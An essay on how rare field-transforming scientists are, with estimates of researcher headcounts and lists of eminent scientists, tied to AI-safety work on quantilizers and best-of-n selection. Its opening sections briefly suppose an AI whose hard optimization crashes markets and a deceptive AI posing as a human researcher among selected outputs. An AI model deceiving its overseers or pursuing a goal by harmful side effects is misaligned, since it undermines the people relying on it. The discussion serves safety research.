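# How Rare the Most Transformative Scientists Are, and What It Would Take to Sample at Their Level

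## The question and the quantities behind it

A few scientists changed the basic theory or method of a whole field, as Isaac Newton did in mechanics, Charles Darwin in biology, and Albert Einstein in physics. Many millions of other people have done research without doing so. The rarity of these transformative scientists is their number divided by the number of people who have ever done research.

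The figure bears on a question about generative models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text, images or code resembling their training data. If such a model reproduced human research faithfully, with dull, faulty and brilliant work in the same proportions as people produce them, how far into the upper tail would one have to reach to find work at the level of Einstein's or Darwin's? A single random output would almost certainly be ordinary. Reaching that level would require raising the quality of the outputs, and the rarity of such scientists gives a first idea of how much.

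K is the number of transformative scientists, and N is the size of the researcher population, meaning everyone who has ever done research. The rarity of transformative scientists is p = K/N. For example, if 5 of a learned society's 5,000 members have won a certain prize, the rarity of winners in the society is 1 in 1,000. For transformative scientists, the central case is 100 people among 30 million researchers, or 1 in 300,000. This is an illustration with wide error bars, since neither number is an actual count.

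Rarities this small are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. If a group makes up a fraction p of a population, its rarity in bits is log₂(1/p), the number of times one has to halve the population to isolate the group. The prizewinners, at 1 in 1,000, are at about 10 bits, because ten halvings take 1,024 people down to one. The central case is about 18.2 bits. A count that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the answer by one bit, and a factor of ten shifts it by 3.3. These small shifts make the estimate look more reliable than it is, because each additional bit doubles the number of outputs the search requires.

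### Why people in AI safety ask

Much of the worry in AI safety is about systems that search very hard for whatever scores highest. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't mention market crashes. A mild search probably finds some good trades, but an exhaustive one may choose trades that also crash the market.

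Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it strongly. In the best-known wording, a measure of success stops being a good one when it becomes the target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits this wording to Strathern in 1997.

In an example from *Another view of quantilizers*, a paperclip factory's output is a fair guide to how useful the factory is to its owner, until the output grows so enormous that something must have gone badly wrong. This can happen because a score that is accurate on average over ordinary options can still be very wrong about a rare one. An option that turns up once in a million draws can be overrated by a million points and add only one point to the average error, yet a search for the highest score favors options like that.

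Taylor proposed searching less hard, in a controlled way. The method starts from a base distribution, which is the distribution of outputs a model gives before any selection for good ones. For a chess program that imitates club players, the base distribution is the moves club players make, including blunders. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of its base distribution instead of taking the best option. With q = 0.1, the chess program would rank the club players' moves and play a random one from the best tenth.

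If the base distribution consists of human actions, bizarre strategies stay rare. In MIRI's example, a quantilizer meant to reduce cancer would seldom do so by raising the rate of another fatal disease, because hardly any human would try that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected each apple.

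The comfort wears off as the heap shrinks. Out of a million apples, the shiniest thousandth is still a thousand apples. The shiniest 300,000th is about three, and if the rotten apple happens to have a good shine, the chance of picking it is now one in three. (Taylor's bound on a quantilizer's expected cost, at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, has the same shape.)

Searching for better outputs is therefore risky, but limiting the search only helps if the outputs still within reach are good enough for the task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a model that samples once from the actions of a good human is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because a random good person does neither. Taking the best of many samples selects the work of abler people, or of a biologist on the best day of their career. With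 enough samples, it may select something that is no longer human in character, such as the output of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

Many of these writers want to use AI for research, especially research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes using a very capable model to simulate a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) have a more modest goal in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider careful steering of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of them. If alignment needs a great deal of competent work, a model can supply it from a few bits up the distribution, where the safety argument is still strong. But a scientist as rare as Einstein is about 18 bits up, and if alignment needs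 one, the safety guarantee weakens by a factor of 300,000 and may not be worth much.

How quickly stronger selection goes wrong depends on the tails of two distributions, the true goal's and the measurement error's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models strong optimization as keeping an ever smaller top fraction of candidates, ranked by a measure that mixes the true goal with error. When the true goal has the heavier tail, meaning that its extreme values are comparatively common, selection stays useful however strong it gets. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, further selection becomes useless and then harmful, keeping candidates that are worse on the true goal than those a milder cut would have kept. For research, the question is whether real discoveries outnumber brilliant-looking mistakes among outputs impressive enough to rank 1 in 300,000. The letters that physics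 departments receive from amateur theorists are a reason not to assume that they do.

### Gillen's rule of thumb

Jeremy Gillen's post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, which LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* index page dates to January 2, 2023, directly links a quantilizer's setting to a rank among people. Gillen wanted an assistant for alignment research that would stay safely bounded, and he needed a rough sense of how capable it could be. His rule of thumb is that a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions is roughly as intelligent as a 1-in-1,000 human. By the same rule, the central case calls for q = 1/300,000.

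The reasoning relies on a definition of intelligence by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist. It scores a policy, or rule for acting, by the share of randomly drawn policies that would do at least as well. The smaller the share, the higher the score, on a logarithmic scale. A pick from the top thousandth of human actions has at most a thousandth of human actions above it, so it scores about 10 bits, as does a person whom only one human in a thousand can match. The two figures agree only if the random draws come from the quantilizer's own base distribution. They differ by a constant if the draws come from a broader pool, such as one that includes a lot of senseless behaviour.

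Gillen warned that the intuition is a very rough approximation and leaves out generality. Kosoy's definition averages over many environments, so a high score requires competence at many kinds of tasks, whereas a quantilizer's q describes a position in one ranking for one task. For example, a chess player can find one grandmaster-level move without being a grandmaster.

The rule also goes from describing actions to describing people, which matters more for science. If every researcher wrote the same number of papers and always worked at one fixed level, the best thousandth of papers would be exactly those written by the best thousandth of researchers, and the rule would hold. If instead all researchers were equally able and luck decided which papers turned out well, the best thousandth of papers would be scattered across all researchers and wouldn't correspond to any particular person. Actual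 science is presumably somewhere in between, and where it falls determines how much we can infer about a model's outputs from a count of Einsteins.

### Conditioning, selection and the judge

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In practice, there are two ways to move a model's outputs up the distribution, and they fail in different ways.

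Conditioning means changing what the model starts from, through a prompt or training, so that better outputs become more probable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives an example in which one prompt asks for the plan of a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and a second adds that the person is extremely capable. The second prompt should improve the typical answer without anyone ranking or discarding outputs. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen material or rewards, can have the same effect, and Hubinger and colleagues also count it as conditioning. They note that one can condition only on observations, meaning things that might appear in the data, and not directly on the facts behind them. For example, a prompt can specify a page that looks like the work of a great physicist, but the training data determines whether the model is likely to continue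 it with great physics or a good imitation of the style.

Selection means drawing many outputs and keeping those that score highest. A novelist who drafts eight opening paragraphs and keeps one has applied about 3 bits of selection. Keeping only the best of n outputs is called best-of-n.

Selection needs a judge to do the scoring, which can be a proof checker, an experiment, a person or another model. A proof checker that accepts or rejects each of a thousand attempted proofs is about as reliable as a judge can be. People are less reliable, even on questions with definite answers. Physicists recently gave several AI systems 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each close to a day's work for a world-class expert, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. According to the Russian-language report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), the physicists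 at first marked several of the model's correct answers as wrong, and found the mistakes in their own solutions only after consulting other experts. A selection procedure that relied on their initial marking would have discarded those correct answers.

The opposite error, overrating a candidate, does more damage as n grows. The top-scoring candidate among many tends to be one the judge overrated, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* notes that this happens even when the judge's scores are right on average. A judge also has much less evidence for assessing a proposal to rebuild the foundations of a field than for assessing solutions to the physics problems, which had answers.

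### From a headcount to a model

The estimate starts with the number of researchers, which depends on how research is defined. Workable answers include 10, 30 and 100 million. The estimate also needs the number of scientists whom histories credit with changing the basic theory or method of a field. A strict historian might list 10 and a generous one 1,000. Dividing the number of such scientists by the number of researchers gives between 1 in 10,000 (the generous list over the smallest population) and 1 in 10 million (the strict list over the largest), or 13.3 to 23.3 bits. The central case is almost exactly in the middle of that range, which is a reason to use it but not evidence that it is right.

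So far, the rarity is only a rank among people, which leaves open what the rank measures. It surely reflects skill at solving problems, but also the choice of problem, the luck of working when a field was ripe for change, and the credit that goes to whoever publishes first. The physics test shows how widely these can differ. Its problems called for known methods and did not test for fundamentally new discovery. According to the same report, models are still worse at choosing a problem that matters or seeing when to change direction than at solving problems with checkable answers. A model could therefore rank among the very best at calculation without coming close to that level in the kind of work that made Einstein famous.

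Converting the rank into an amount of selection requires taking the number of attempts into account. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein test", which would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system that succeeded on its first try would be very different from one that produced the theory once among 300,000 manuscripts, with nobody in 1911 able to say which manuscript it was. The unit also matters, because the 1 in 300,000 refers to whole careers. If every researcher wrote ten papers, and each transformative scientist changed a field with just one of them, the rarity per paper would be 1 in 3 million, which adds 3.3 bits of selection.

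Everything so far assumes that a model's outputs have the same distribution as human work, which also needs to be checked. Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection of training data to a camera pointed at the world, and the model cannot supply anything the camera could not record. The data include published papers but leave out most of the abandoned notebooks and failed calculations behind them, and authors who publish more take up a larger share. A model's base distribution could therefore sit above or below the work of a random researcher, and its upper tail could be fatter or thinner than the human one.

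## How many people have done research

Nobody has kept a register of everyone who ever did research, so any value of N is an estimate. The estimate starts with the number of researchers working at one time and adds the people who have left research or died. Published figures for the number working at one time range from under 9 million to 97 million, mostly because definitions of research differ.

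### Today's researchers

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, compiles the standard figures from national surveys. It counted about 8.85 million full-time researchers in 2018, according to *COUNTRIES SPEND LESS THAN 1% OF GDP ON RESEARCH* (2021), a summary by NACOSTI, Kenya's science commission. The latest rate, from the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), is 1,486 researchers per million inhabitants in 2023. That comes to about 12.0 million researchers in a world population of roughly 8.1 billion.

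Growth explains most of the difference between the two counts, but probably not all of it. In 2015 there were 1,141 researchers per million people, or about 8.4 million in a population of 7.4 billion. The number has since grown by 4.4% a year on average, which would give 9.6 million by 2018 rather than 8.85 million, so UNESCO has presumably revised its older figures upward.

The definition of a researcher is broad. Our World in Data, which republishes the UNESCO series, describes researchers as professionals who create new knowledge, products, processes or methods, or who manage such projects. This includes historians, engineers who develop new gearboxes at car companies, and master's and doctoral students who do research.

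The unit is the full-time equivalent, which is the hours someone spends on research divided by the hours of a normal full-time job. A lecturer who spends 40% of the working week on research counts as 0.4 of a researcher. This unit is sensible for comparing how much research countries do, but calculating rarity requires a headcount, because K is a number of people. A survey of employers would have missed Darwin, who had no employer, and would have recorded zero research time for Einstein, who was an examiner at the Swiss patent office when he published special relativity in 1905.

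### Employers' answers and graduates' answers

Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2023) tried to convert full-time equivalents into a headcount in *How many people in the world do research and development?* They began with UNESCO's employer surveys for 105 countries in 2014–2018, which add up to 14.3 million full-time equivalents of research and development (R&D) personnel. Besides researchers, this includes technicians, managers and clerical staff who work directly on projects, but not cleaners or canteen staff. Researchers make up close to 60% of the total, or about 8.6 million full-time equivalents, which agrees well with UNESCO's count for 2018.

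Employers may not know or report all the R&D their staff do, so Ayan and colleagues used the National Survey of College Graduates, in which the US Census Bureau asks people directly about their work. In 2017, about 3.4 million American graduates gave R&D as their primary work activity and 6.1 million as their secondary one. Another 11.3 million said they spent at least a tenth of their time on it. Altogether, more than 20 million Americans reported doing some R&D at work.

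Each group was given a weight so that these answers could be compared with UNESCO's figure. A full-time worker whose primary activity is R&D counted as 1, one whose secondary activity is R&D as 0.25, and one who only does some R&D as 0.1, with lower weights for part-timers. The total came to 5.65 million full-time equivalents, 2.6 times UNESCO's 2.16 million for the United States. The weights are guesses, but they don't account for the whole gap, because people whose primary activity is R&D alone add up to 3.2 million full-time equivalents, about 1.5 times UNESCO's figure. UNESCO's figure for the United States is also an extrapolation from a baseline about 20 years old.

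The paper then extended the American result to the rest of the world as a thought experiment. Counting only people whose primary activity is R&D, it used the US ratio of R&D workers to college graduates to scale each country's UNESCO figure, adjusting for how many graduates the country has. This gave 23.2 million full-time equivalents, 62% more than employers report. Converted using each country's own ratio of people to full-time equivalents, that is 35.0 million people. Including people whose secondary activity is R&D raised the total to 97 million.

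An earlier draft, *How many researchers are there in the world?* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021), gave the figure of 97 million with few caveats. The published version calls the assumptions "heroic" and says the totals are probably too high. One assumption is that other economies use their graduates as the American economy does. The extrapolation raises the figure for the European Union and its close neighbours by only 20%, but it triples the figure for Latin America, whose economies are much less like the American one. Much of the added total therefore comes from places where the method is least reliable.

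In the American data, 71% of people whose primary activity is R&D work in business, 59% have no degree above a bachelor's, and only 12% have a doctorate. About one in eight is a general manager, and 3.5% work in sales and marketing. Schoolteachers are under 1% of the group, but their share rises to 6.2% if people whose secondary activity is R&D are included, presumably because many teachers regard developing lessons as development. Most of these people were probably never in a position to overturn a science.

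Missing countries affect the total much less than the definition does. The 105 countries leave out some, such as Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria, for lack of data. However, Science|Business' *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8m* reported that the G20 countries have 88.8% of the world's researchers by UNESCO's count, so even doubling the number everywhere else would add only about 11%.

UNESCO's latest figure is 12.0 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2023, not counting technicians and clerical staff. In the extrapolation by Ayan and colleagues, the ratio of people to full-time equivalents is 35.0 to 23.2, or about 1.5, which would make the 12.0 million about 18 million people. This assumes that researchers split their time about as much as other R&D staff do. They may split it more, since many of them also teach.

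### Counting authors

Another approach is to count the names on published papers, which doesn't depend on how people describe their jobs. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) reports 15,153,100 author identifiers for 1996–2011 in Scopus, a large database of scientific literature. Only 150,608 of them, just under 1%, had a paper in every one of the 16 years. This group wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all the papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

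A Scopus author identifier does not always correspond to one person. *‘Seed + expand’* explains that Scopus assigns papers to authors by similarity in affiliation, publication history, subject and co-authors. Scopus may therefore give two identifiers to a chemist who changes both university and subject, or a single identifier to two chemists called J. Smith in the same department.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *The 1% of Scientific Outputs* (2014) argued that such errors could invalidate the whole analysis. It cited Paul Albert of Weill Cornell Medical College, who checked more than 1,000 Scopus records and found that over 700 were affected by splitting, where one person has several records. Splitting turns one long career into several short ones, which are then counted among the authors who appear only briefly. Ioannidis and colleagues had checked only 20 names themselves, and all 20 were real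 people who had published every year. That is some evidence that this core group is real, but it is little help in judging the other 99%.

Other errors make the count too low. When a large collaboration publishes under a group name, Scopus records the group and leaves out its members. The standard for authorship also changed, so work that earned only an acknowledgement in 1996 could earn authorship by 2011.

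The Scopus figure of 15 million includes everyone who published at any time in 16 years, whereas the World Bank's figure of 8.9 million is the number of people in R&D at one time. The Scholarly Kitchen also cited the lower World Bank figure as a reason to think 15 million too many, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because many people enter and leave research over 16 years. How many do so depends on how long people stay in research, and so does the number who have ever done research.

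Authorship is a good sign of research among people with doctorates. Ayan and colleagues report that 86% of American doctorate holders whose primary activity is R&D have at least one publication. Authorship is a poor guide to industrial development, where people without doctorates do most of the work and much of it is never published in a journal.

### The scientists of the past

Rough estimates usually put the number of scientists in the mid-1700s at a few hundred. If there were 300 in 1750 and 12 million in 2023, the number grew by an average of 3.9% a year and doubled about every 18 years. Starting from 500 gives 3.7%. The comparison is loose because the 12 million include industrial engineers and doctoral students, who had no close equivalent in the 1750s. Even so, the long-run rate is close to the 4.4% of recent years.

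Robert Gascoigne, a historian of science, catalogued about 12,000 practitioners from the period up to 1900. The catalogue includes only people whose names survive, so it would leave out a village doctor who kept careful notes on fevers but never published, and most of the assistants who worked in other people's laboratories. Its total is therefore a poor denominator for calculating how rare the most important scientists were. Gascoigne also marked out the thousand most important scientists, who make up about 1 in 12 of the people he listed but would be a smaller fraction of everyone who did research.

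Assuming steady growth gives a rough estimate of how many people the catalogue leaves out. A community of 300 in 1750 that grew by 3.9% a year would have reached about 100,000 by 1900, and somewhere between 150,000 and 300,000 people would have belonged to it by then. If that is right, Gascoigne's catalogue includes fewer than one in ten of them. But even 300,000 people are only 1% of a researcher population of 30 million, so a large error in the count before 1900 hardly changes N.

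### From a stock to a total

A short calculation turns today's stock into the number of people who ever entered research. Suppose that the number of new entrants grows at a steady rate g, and that everyone stays for C years. If people are now entering at a rate of E a year, the rate a years ago was E·e^(−ga). Adding up all past years gives E/g people who ever entered. The people still at work are those who entered within the last C years, and they number E(1 − e^(−gC))/g. This is the stock S, so that

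everyone who ever entered = S / (1 − e^(−gC)).

The term e^(−gC) is the share of all entrants who have already left. With growth of 4% a year and careers of 30 years, that share is e^(−1.2), or 0.30, so 70% of everyone who ever entered still works and the total is 1.4 S. With careers of 10 years, the share is e^(−0.4), or 0.67, and the total is 3 S.

Short careers raise the total because more people pass through the same number of jobs. A laboratory with ten positions employs ten people over 30 years if everyone stays, and thirty if everyone leaves after ten years. The growth rate matters less. At 3% growth, the multipliers are 1.7 for 30-year careers and 3.9 for 10-year careers. At 5%, they are 1.3 and 2.5.

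Research careers vary a lot in length. UNESCO's definition includes doctoral students, and many of them never do research again after their degree. If half of all entrants stay for 5 years and the other half for 30, the multiplier is about 2.3, a little more than if everyone stayed for the average of 17.5 years. The Scopus data are consistent with many short careers, but they don't measure career length. The test of publishing every year excludes a researcher who published in 15 of the 16 years as well as one who wrote a single paper and left.

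The same reasoning applies to the Scopus count. With 4% growth and 10-year careers, 7.7 million authors in 2011 are enough to produce 15.2 million names over the preceding 16 years. With 30-year careers, 12.6 million are needed. The World Bank's figure of 8.9 million lies between these, so the sources are consistent, but that doesn't show that the identifiers are accurate.

Between 33 and 43 million names have ever appeared on a paper of the kind Scopus covers, assuming the growth rate in the Scopus count also held before 1996 and holds through 2026. If splitting one person's papers among several names has made that total 50% too high, the number of people is 22 to 28 million.

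### How many of them are alive

Derek de Solla Price, who founded the quantitative study of science, wrote in *Science Since Babylon* (1961) that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. This well-known claim follows from the same formula.

The share of all scientists who are still alive depends on L, the number of years between entering research and dying, rather than on the length of a career. If the number of scientists doubles every D years, that share is 1 − 2^(−L/D). Price put the doubling time at roughly 15 years. If L is 45 years, the number doubles three times, so one-eighth of all scientists entered before the oldest survivors did, and 87.5% are alive. Price's lower figure of 80% corresponds to an L of about 35 years, and his upper figure of 90% to about 50.

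The claim is therefore mostly a fact about exponential growth, and it holds only while that growth continues. Price thought that science was already close to saturation in 1961. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, checked whether the claim still held half a century later, using the number of doctorates awarded each year in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and China. American doctorates grew exponentially until 1971 and then began to level off, but growth in China made up for the slowdown from the 1980s, and the total has doubled about every 18 years since 1961. Assuming that people receive the degree at 27 and die at 80, Gastfriend counted everyone with a doctorate from 1959 or later as alive, which was 90% of the recipients in his data.

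The formula gives nearly the same answer. With a doubling time of 18 years and 53 years of life after the doctorate, the living share is 87%. Using 15 years for the doubling time before 1959, and leaving out everyone before 1900 as Gastfriend did, raises it to just under 90%.

The data are less complete than the agreement suggests. For most of the countries other than the United States, the figures go back only to 1999, and Gastfriend extended them backward in a straight line to the year of each country's first doctorates. A straight line usually lies above an exponential curve between the same endpoints, so this probably overcounts early doctorates and makes the living share too low. Leaving out Germany makes it too high, because German universities awarded many research doctorates well before 1959. Neither error is likely to move the share outside Price's range.

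Dividing today's 12.0 million researchers by 0.9 gives about 13 million, which underestimates N because the 90% of all researchers in history who are still alive include those who have retired or changed careers. With 4% annual growth and 53 years of life after entry, 88% of all entrants are alive, but only 70% are still in research if careers last 30 years, and only 33% if they last 10.

### Three values of N

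The table applies the two multipliers to four definitions of who counts as having done research. The first row uses the US figure that 12% of people whose main work is R&D have a doctorate. Applying it to all 35 million such people worldwide is a rough guess.

| Who counts | At work at one time | Ever, with 30-year careers | Ever, with 10-year careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a doctorate whose main work is R&D | 4.2 million | 6 million | 13 million |
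| Researchers as UNESCO defines them, in heads | 18 million | 26 million | 55 million |
| Anyone whose main work is R&D | 35 million | 50 million | 106 million |
| Anyone whose main or secondary work is R&D | 97 million | 139 million | 294 million |

An N of 10 million covers people who trained to the level of a doctorate, or the closest equivalent in their time, and then made research their main work. This includes Darwin, who had no doctorate, but excludes most industrial engineers and nearly all technicians.

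We take N to be 30 million, counting everyone who has worked as a researcher in UNESCO's sense, including those who stayed only a few years. This is on the low side, since the table's estimates range from 26 to 55 million and a mix of short and long careers would give about 41 million. The author count gives a slightly lower figure, 22 to 28 million after correcting for splitting. The table's estimates rely on surveys of employers, while the author count relies on names in a database. These methods have little in common, so their rough agreement is the best support for using 30 million as the central case.

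An N of 100 million includes everyone whose main work has ever been R&D, including technicians, project managers and people who spent a few years in product development. To reach that number, we have to assume that careers are short and also accept the extrapolation from American graduates, which its authors think is probably too high.

The total could exceed 100 million, and come close to 300 million, if it included everyone who ever did R&D alongside their main work. That would add about 1.6 bits to the rarity. But if the American figures are a guide, about a third of the additional people would be general managers, schoolteachers, or sales and marketing staff. A transformative scientist's rank in this larger group would be a poor measure of how hard it is to stand out among scientists.

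## How many scientists are credited with transforming a field

K, the number of transformative scientists, is harder to estimate than N because we have to decide how large a change must be to count as transforming a field, and how many people to credit with each change. Historians disagree about both, and their answers would put K anywhere from a handful to hundreds of thousands.

### What counts as a transformation

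Most discussions start from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science. Kuhn called what a revolution replaces a "paradigm". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), a paradigm grows out of a few solved problems that researchers use as models for further work. For example, later physicists learned from Newton's explanation of the planets' orbits to look for the forces in a problem and calculate the motion from them. Kuhn called such work "normal science".

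Normal science is so detailed that it eventually turns up anomalies, results the paradigm can't explain. Researchers live with most of them. But if important anomalies survive the best attempts to resolve them, the community loses confidence in the paradigm and starts considering alternatives. A revolution happens when leading researchers adopt one of these alternatives, which has its own model problems and standards for a good answer. A revolution may need few new observations, as with relativity, which mostly reorganized familiar material.

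Kuhn also counted changes smaller than relativity as revolutions. He thought James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism were just as revolutionary for the smaller group of physicists they affected. The philosopher Ian Hacking, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1986, pointed out that Kuhn's book is about hundreds of revolutions, each typically involving at most a hundred or so investigators at first. They include the discovery of X-rays and the electric battery of 1800. According to the LitCharts study guide to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn later said that the smallest revolutions, which may affect as few as 25 people, were the most important for his argument.

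Counting everyone who started a revolution that small would make K much larger. If every group of 100 specialists had one revolution in a working lifetime, started by one person, then 1 researcher in 100 would be transformative, or 300,000 out of 30 million. The rarity would drop from 18.2 bits to 6.6.

Other scholars use the word "revolution" more sparingly. Herbert Butterfield, the historian who made "the scientific revolution" a standard phrase, meant a single event that lasted from 1300 to 1800. A few historians have proposed a second or third event of the same size, but Hacking remarked that they are "still counting on one hand". The philosopher Ernan McMullin doubts that even the two great upheavals of twentieth-century physics were deep revolutions.

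K falls between these extremes because it requires a change in the basic theory or method of a field. We define a field as a discipline or a large branch of one, such as chemistry, genetics or electromagnetism. A better way to grow one kind of crystal doesn't count, even if it changes how 25 people work.

### Cohen's four tests

I. Bernard Cohen, a historian of science, tried to identify scientific revolutions from what people said about them. His *Revolution in Science* (1985) sets four tests. The scientists involved and their contemporaries must have believed that a revolution was under way. Later writings in the field must treat it as one, and later historians and the scientists working in the field today must agree.

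Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry passes easily. He announced a revolution himself in the 1780s, and chemists and historians have agreed with him ever since. Plate tectonics, the theory that the continents ride on slowly moving plates, passes just as clearly, but it may not be a revolution in Kuhn's sense because geologists had no strong feeling of crisis beforehand.

Copernicus does not qualify as having transformed astronomy. He was conservative, and few people paid attention to his work for half a century. Astronomy changed little until around 1610, when Johannes Kepler and Galileo connected the sun-centred system with mechanics. Max Planck is also a doubtful case, although his radiation formula of 1900 became fundamental to quantum theory. Kuhn studied the episode closely and found it hard to justify the claim that Planck was a revolutionary in 1900, or that he thought he was one.

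Hacking objected that Cohen's tests mostly check whether people used the word "revolution", not whether the science changed. Around the 1790s, physicians stopped explaining illness as an imbalance of vital fluids and began to locate diseases in particular organs. Xavier Bichat, a leader of this change, seems never to have called it a revolution, and the word didn't catch on later, so the episode is missing from Cohen's book. People can also stop calling a change a revolution as fashions shift. In 1810 Humphry Davy showed that chlorine is an element, which disproved Lavoisier's theory that all acids contain oxygen. Harvard's new professor of chemistry praised this in 1817 as a second revolution in chemistry, but chemists and historians no longer call it one.

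Cohen's tests therefore probably give too low a count. They are more useful as a warning that K also depends on what later writers chose to celebrate.

### How many people made quantum mechanics?

Even when everyone agrees that a revolution happened, they can disagree about how many people were behind it. In 1999 the magazine Physics World asked more than 250 physicists to name the five people who made the most important contributions to physics, and about 130 replied. Quantum mechanics was one of the discoveries they rated highest. Five of its founders finished in the top 15: Niels Bohr with 47 votes, Werner Heisenberg with 30, Paul Dirac and Erwin Schrödinger with 22 each, and Planck with 16. Together they received 137 votes, compared with 119 for Einstein, though some respondents probably named more than one of the five.

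Many respondents found it hard to choose among the founders. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate in particle theory, voted for Schrödinger but called him "a stand-in" for everyone who had contributed. A historian who followed Weinberg's practice would credit one person with the revolution, but the poll suggests five.

Five is still a strict count. Louis de Broglie proposed that matter behaves like waves, Max Born worked out how the theory yields probabilities, and Wolfgang Pauli found the rule that keeps two electrons out of the same state. All three won Nobel Prizes for this work, but Pauli got two votes in the poll, and Born and de Broglie got none. A generous count would add these three and Einstein, who called his own 1905 paper on light quanta "very revolutionary", for a total of nine.

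K is roughly the number of revolutions multiplied by the number of people credited with each. If we credited nine people instead of one with every revolution, K would be nine times as large, which would lower the rarity by 3.2 bits.

### Lists of eminent scientists

Historians and others have drawn up many lists of eminent scientists. The entry criteria for these lists give an idea of what K could be, although none was designed to pick out transformative scientists.

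One of the widest lists of scientists comes from Wikipedia. To measure scientific output between 1300 and 1850, de Courson, Thouzeau and Baumard (2023), in *Quantifying the scientific revolution*, collected the pages of 6,620 people whom Wikipedia classifies as scientists. Anyone with a page and that classification qualifies, so the list includes Newton, thousands of little-known botanists and astronomers, and the poet Goethe, who did some science.

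The *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, published in 18 volumes between 1970 and 1990, has over 5,000 entries. Its editors chose dead scientists whose work had made an identifiable difference to their field. This criterion is closer to the definition of K, but a careful description of a new group of insects can make an identifiable difference to entomology without changing its basic theory.

In *Human Accomplishment*, the political scientist Charles Murray listed the people who matter most in the arts and sciences from 800 BC to 1950. He included anyone who appears in at least half of the qualified reference works for a field, according to a summary of the book on the blog nomagicpill. The list has 4,002 people, about 1,400 of them in science, mathematics, medicine and technology. Murray concedes that half is an arbitrary threshold, and a stricter one would have given a shorter list.

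Gascoigne's list of a thousand scientists covers 1450 to 1900. He chose them by their prominence in biographical dictionaries, encyclopedias and histories of the individual sciences. *A geohistorical study of ‘The Rise of Modern Science’* (Taylor, Hoyler and Evans, 2008) used the list to map where science was done. It identified workplaces for 834 of the thousand, 422 of whom were nineteenth-century scientists. The list stops before relativity, quantum mechanics and molecular biology, so an equally generous list for all of history would have well over a thousand names.

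The Nobel Prizes cover roughly the period that Gascoigne leaves out. By the end of 2025, about 660 people had won the prize in physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine. The prizes exclude geology, mathematics, and nearly all of evolutionary biology. They are also an imprecise guide to who transformed a field, because many were awarded for a useful discovery or technique rather than for transforming a field. Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, never won, and Einstein won for explaining the photoelectric effect, not for relativity.

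The Physics World poll is the narrowest of these lists. Its respondents named 61 physicists, but 29 of them received only one vote. Einstein, Newton and Maxwell together received 282 of the 610 votes.

### Measuring eminence by space

Historiometry, the statistical study of historical figures, measures their eminence by how much attention later writers pay them. Murray converted each person's share of the space in reference works into a score from 1 to 100. De Courson and his co-authors used the length of a person's Wikipedia page, the number of languages it exists in, and the number of other pages that link to it. Darwin scores highly on links because many biographies of evolutionary biologists mention him.

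These measures are easy to collect and don't depend on a single historian's taste. At least 2,931 people have edited Galileo's page, for example. However, the amount of space a scientist gets reflects interest as well as importance. Much of the text about Galileo covers his trial by the Inquisition, which was not a contribution to physics.

Scores of this kind are extremely uneven. In the 1920s the demographer Alfred Lotka counted the papers of individual scientists and found that about 60% had published only one, while a very few had published a great many. In the simplest version of his formula, the share of authors with x papers is C/x², where C is 6/π² (about 0.61) so that the shares add up to 1. By this formula, 61% of authors have one paper, 15% have two and 0.6% have ten. Murray's eminence scores have the same general shape. The physicists' poll is similar, since nearly half of the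 people named received only one vote.

This shape has no natural gap between the great and the very good. If the formula holds, the number of people above a given score is roughly proportional to 1 divided by that score, so making the cutoff ten times higher leaves about a tenth as many people, wherever the cutoff starts.

### Do the rankings agree?

Defenders of these rankings answer complaints about bias by arguing that different sources give much the same results. de Courson and colleagues found similar differences between countries when they left out the English Wikipedia, and when they looked only at the top 10% of scientists or only at the other 90%. The overall statistics for Gascoigne's thousand also agree well with those of the *Dictionary of scientific biography*. But these comparisons are about whole groups, where overrating one English scientist can offset underrating another,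 so they are weaker evidence that any particular person has the right rank.

The sources agree well on the very top individuals. Murray's reference works and the 1999 poll both put Newton and Einstein first in physics. According to Physics World, Einstein's favourites were Newton, Faraday and Maxwell, and all three made the poll's top 15 decades later.

Even so, the exact order depends on the voting rule. Physics World's *Newton tops PhysicsWeb poll* describes a parallel survey of readers in which a first choice earned five points and a second choice four. More readers voted for Einstein, but Newton won on points. Readers and experts disagreed more further down the list, where Stephen Hawking came 16th among the readers and got one vote from the experts.

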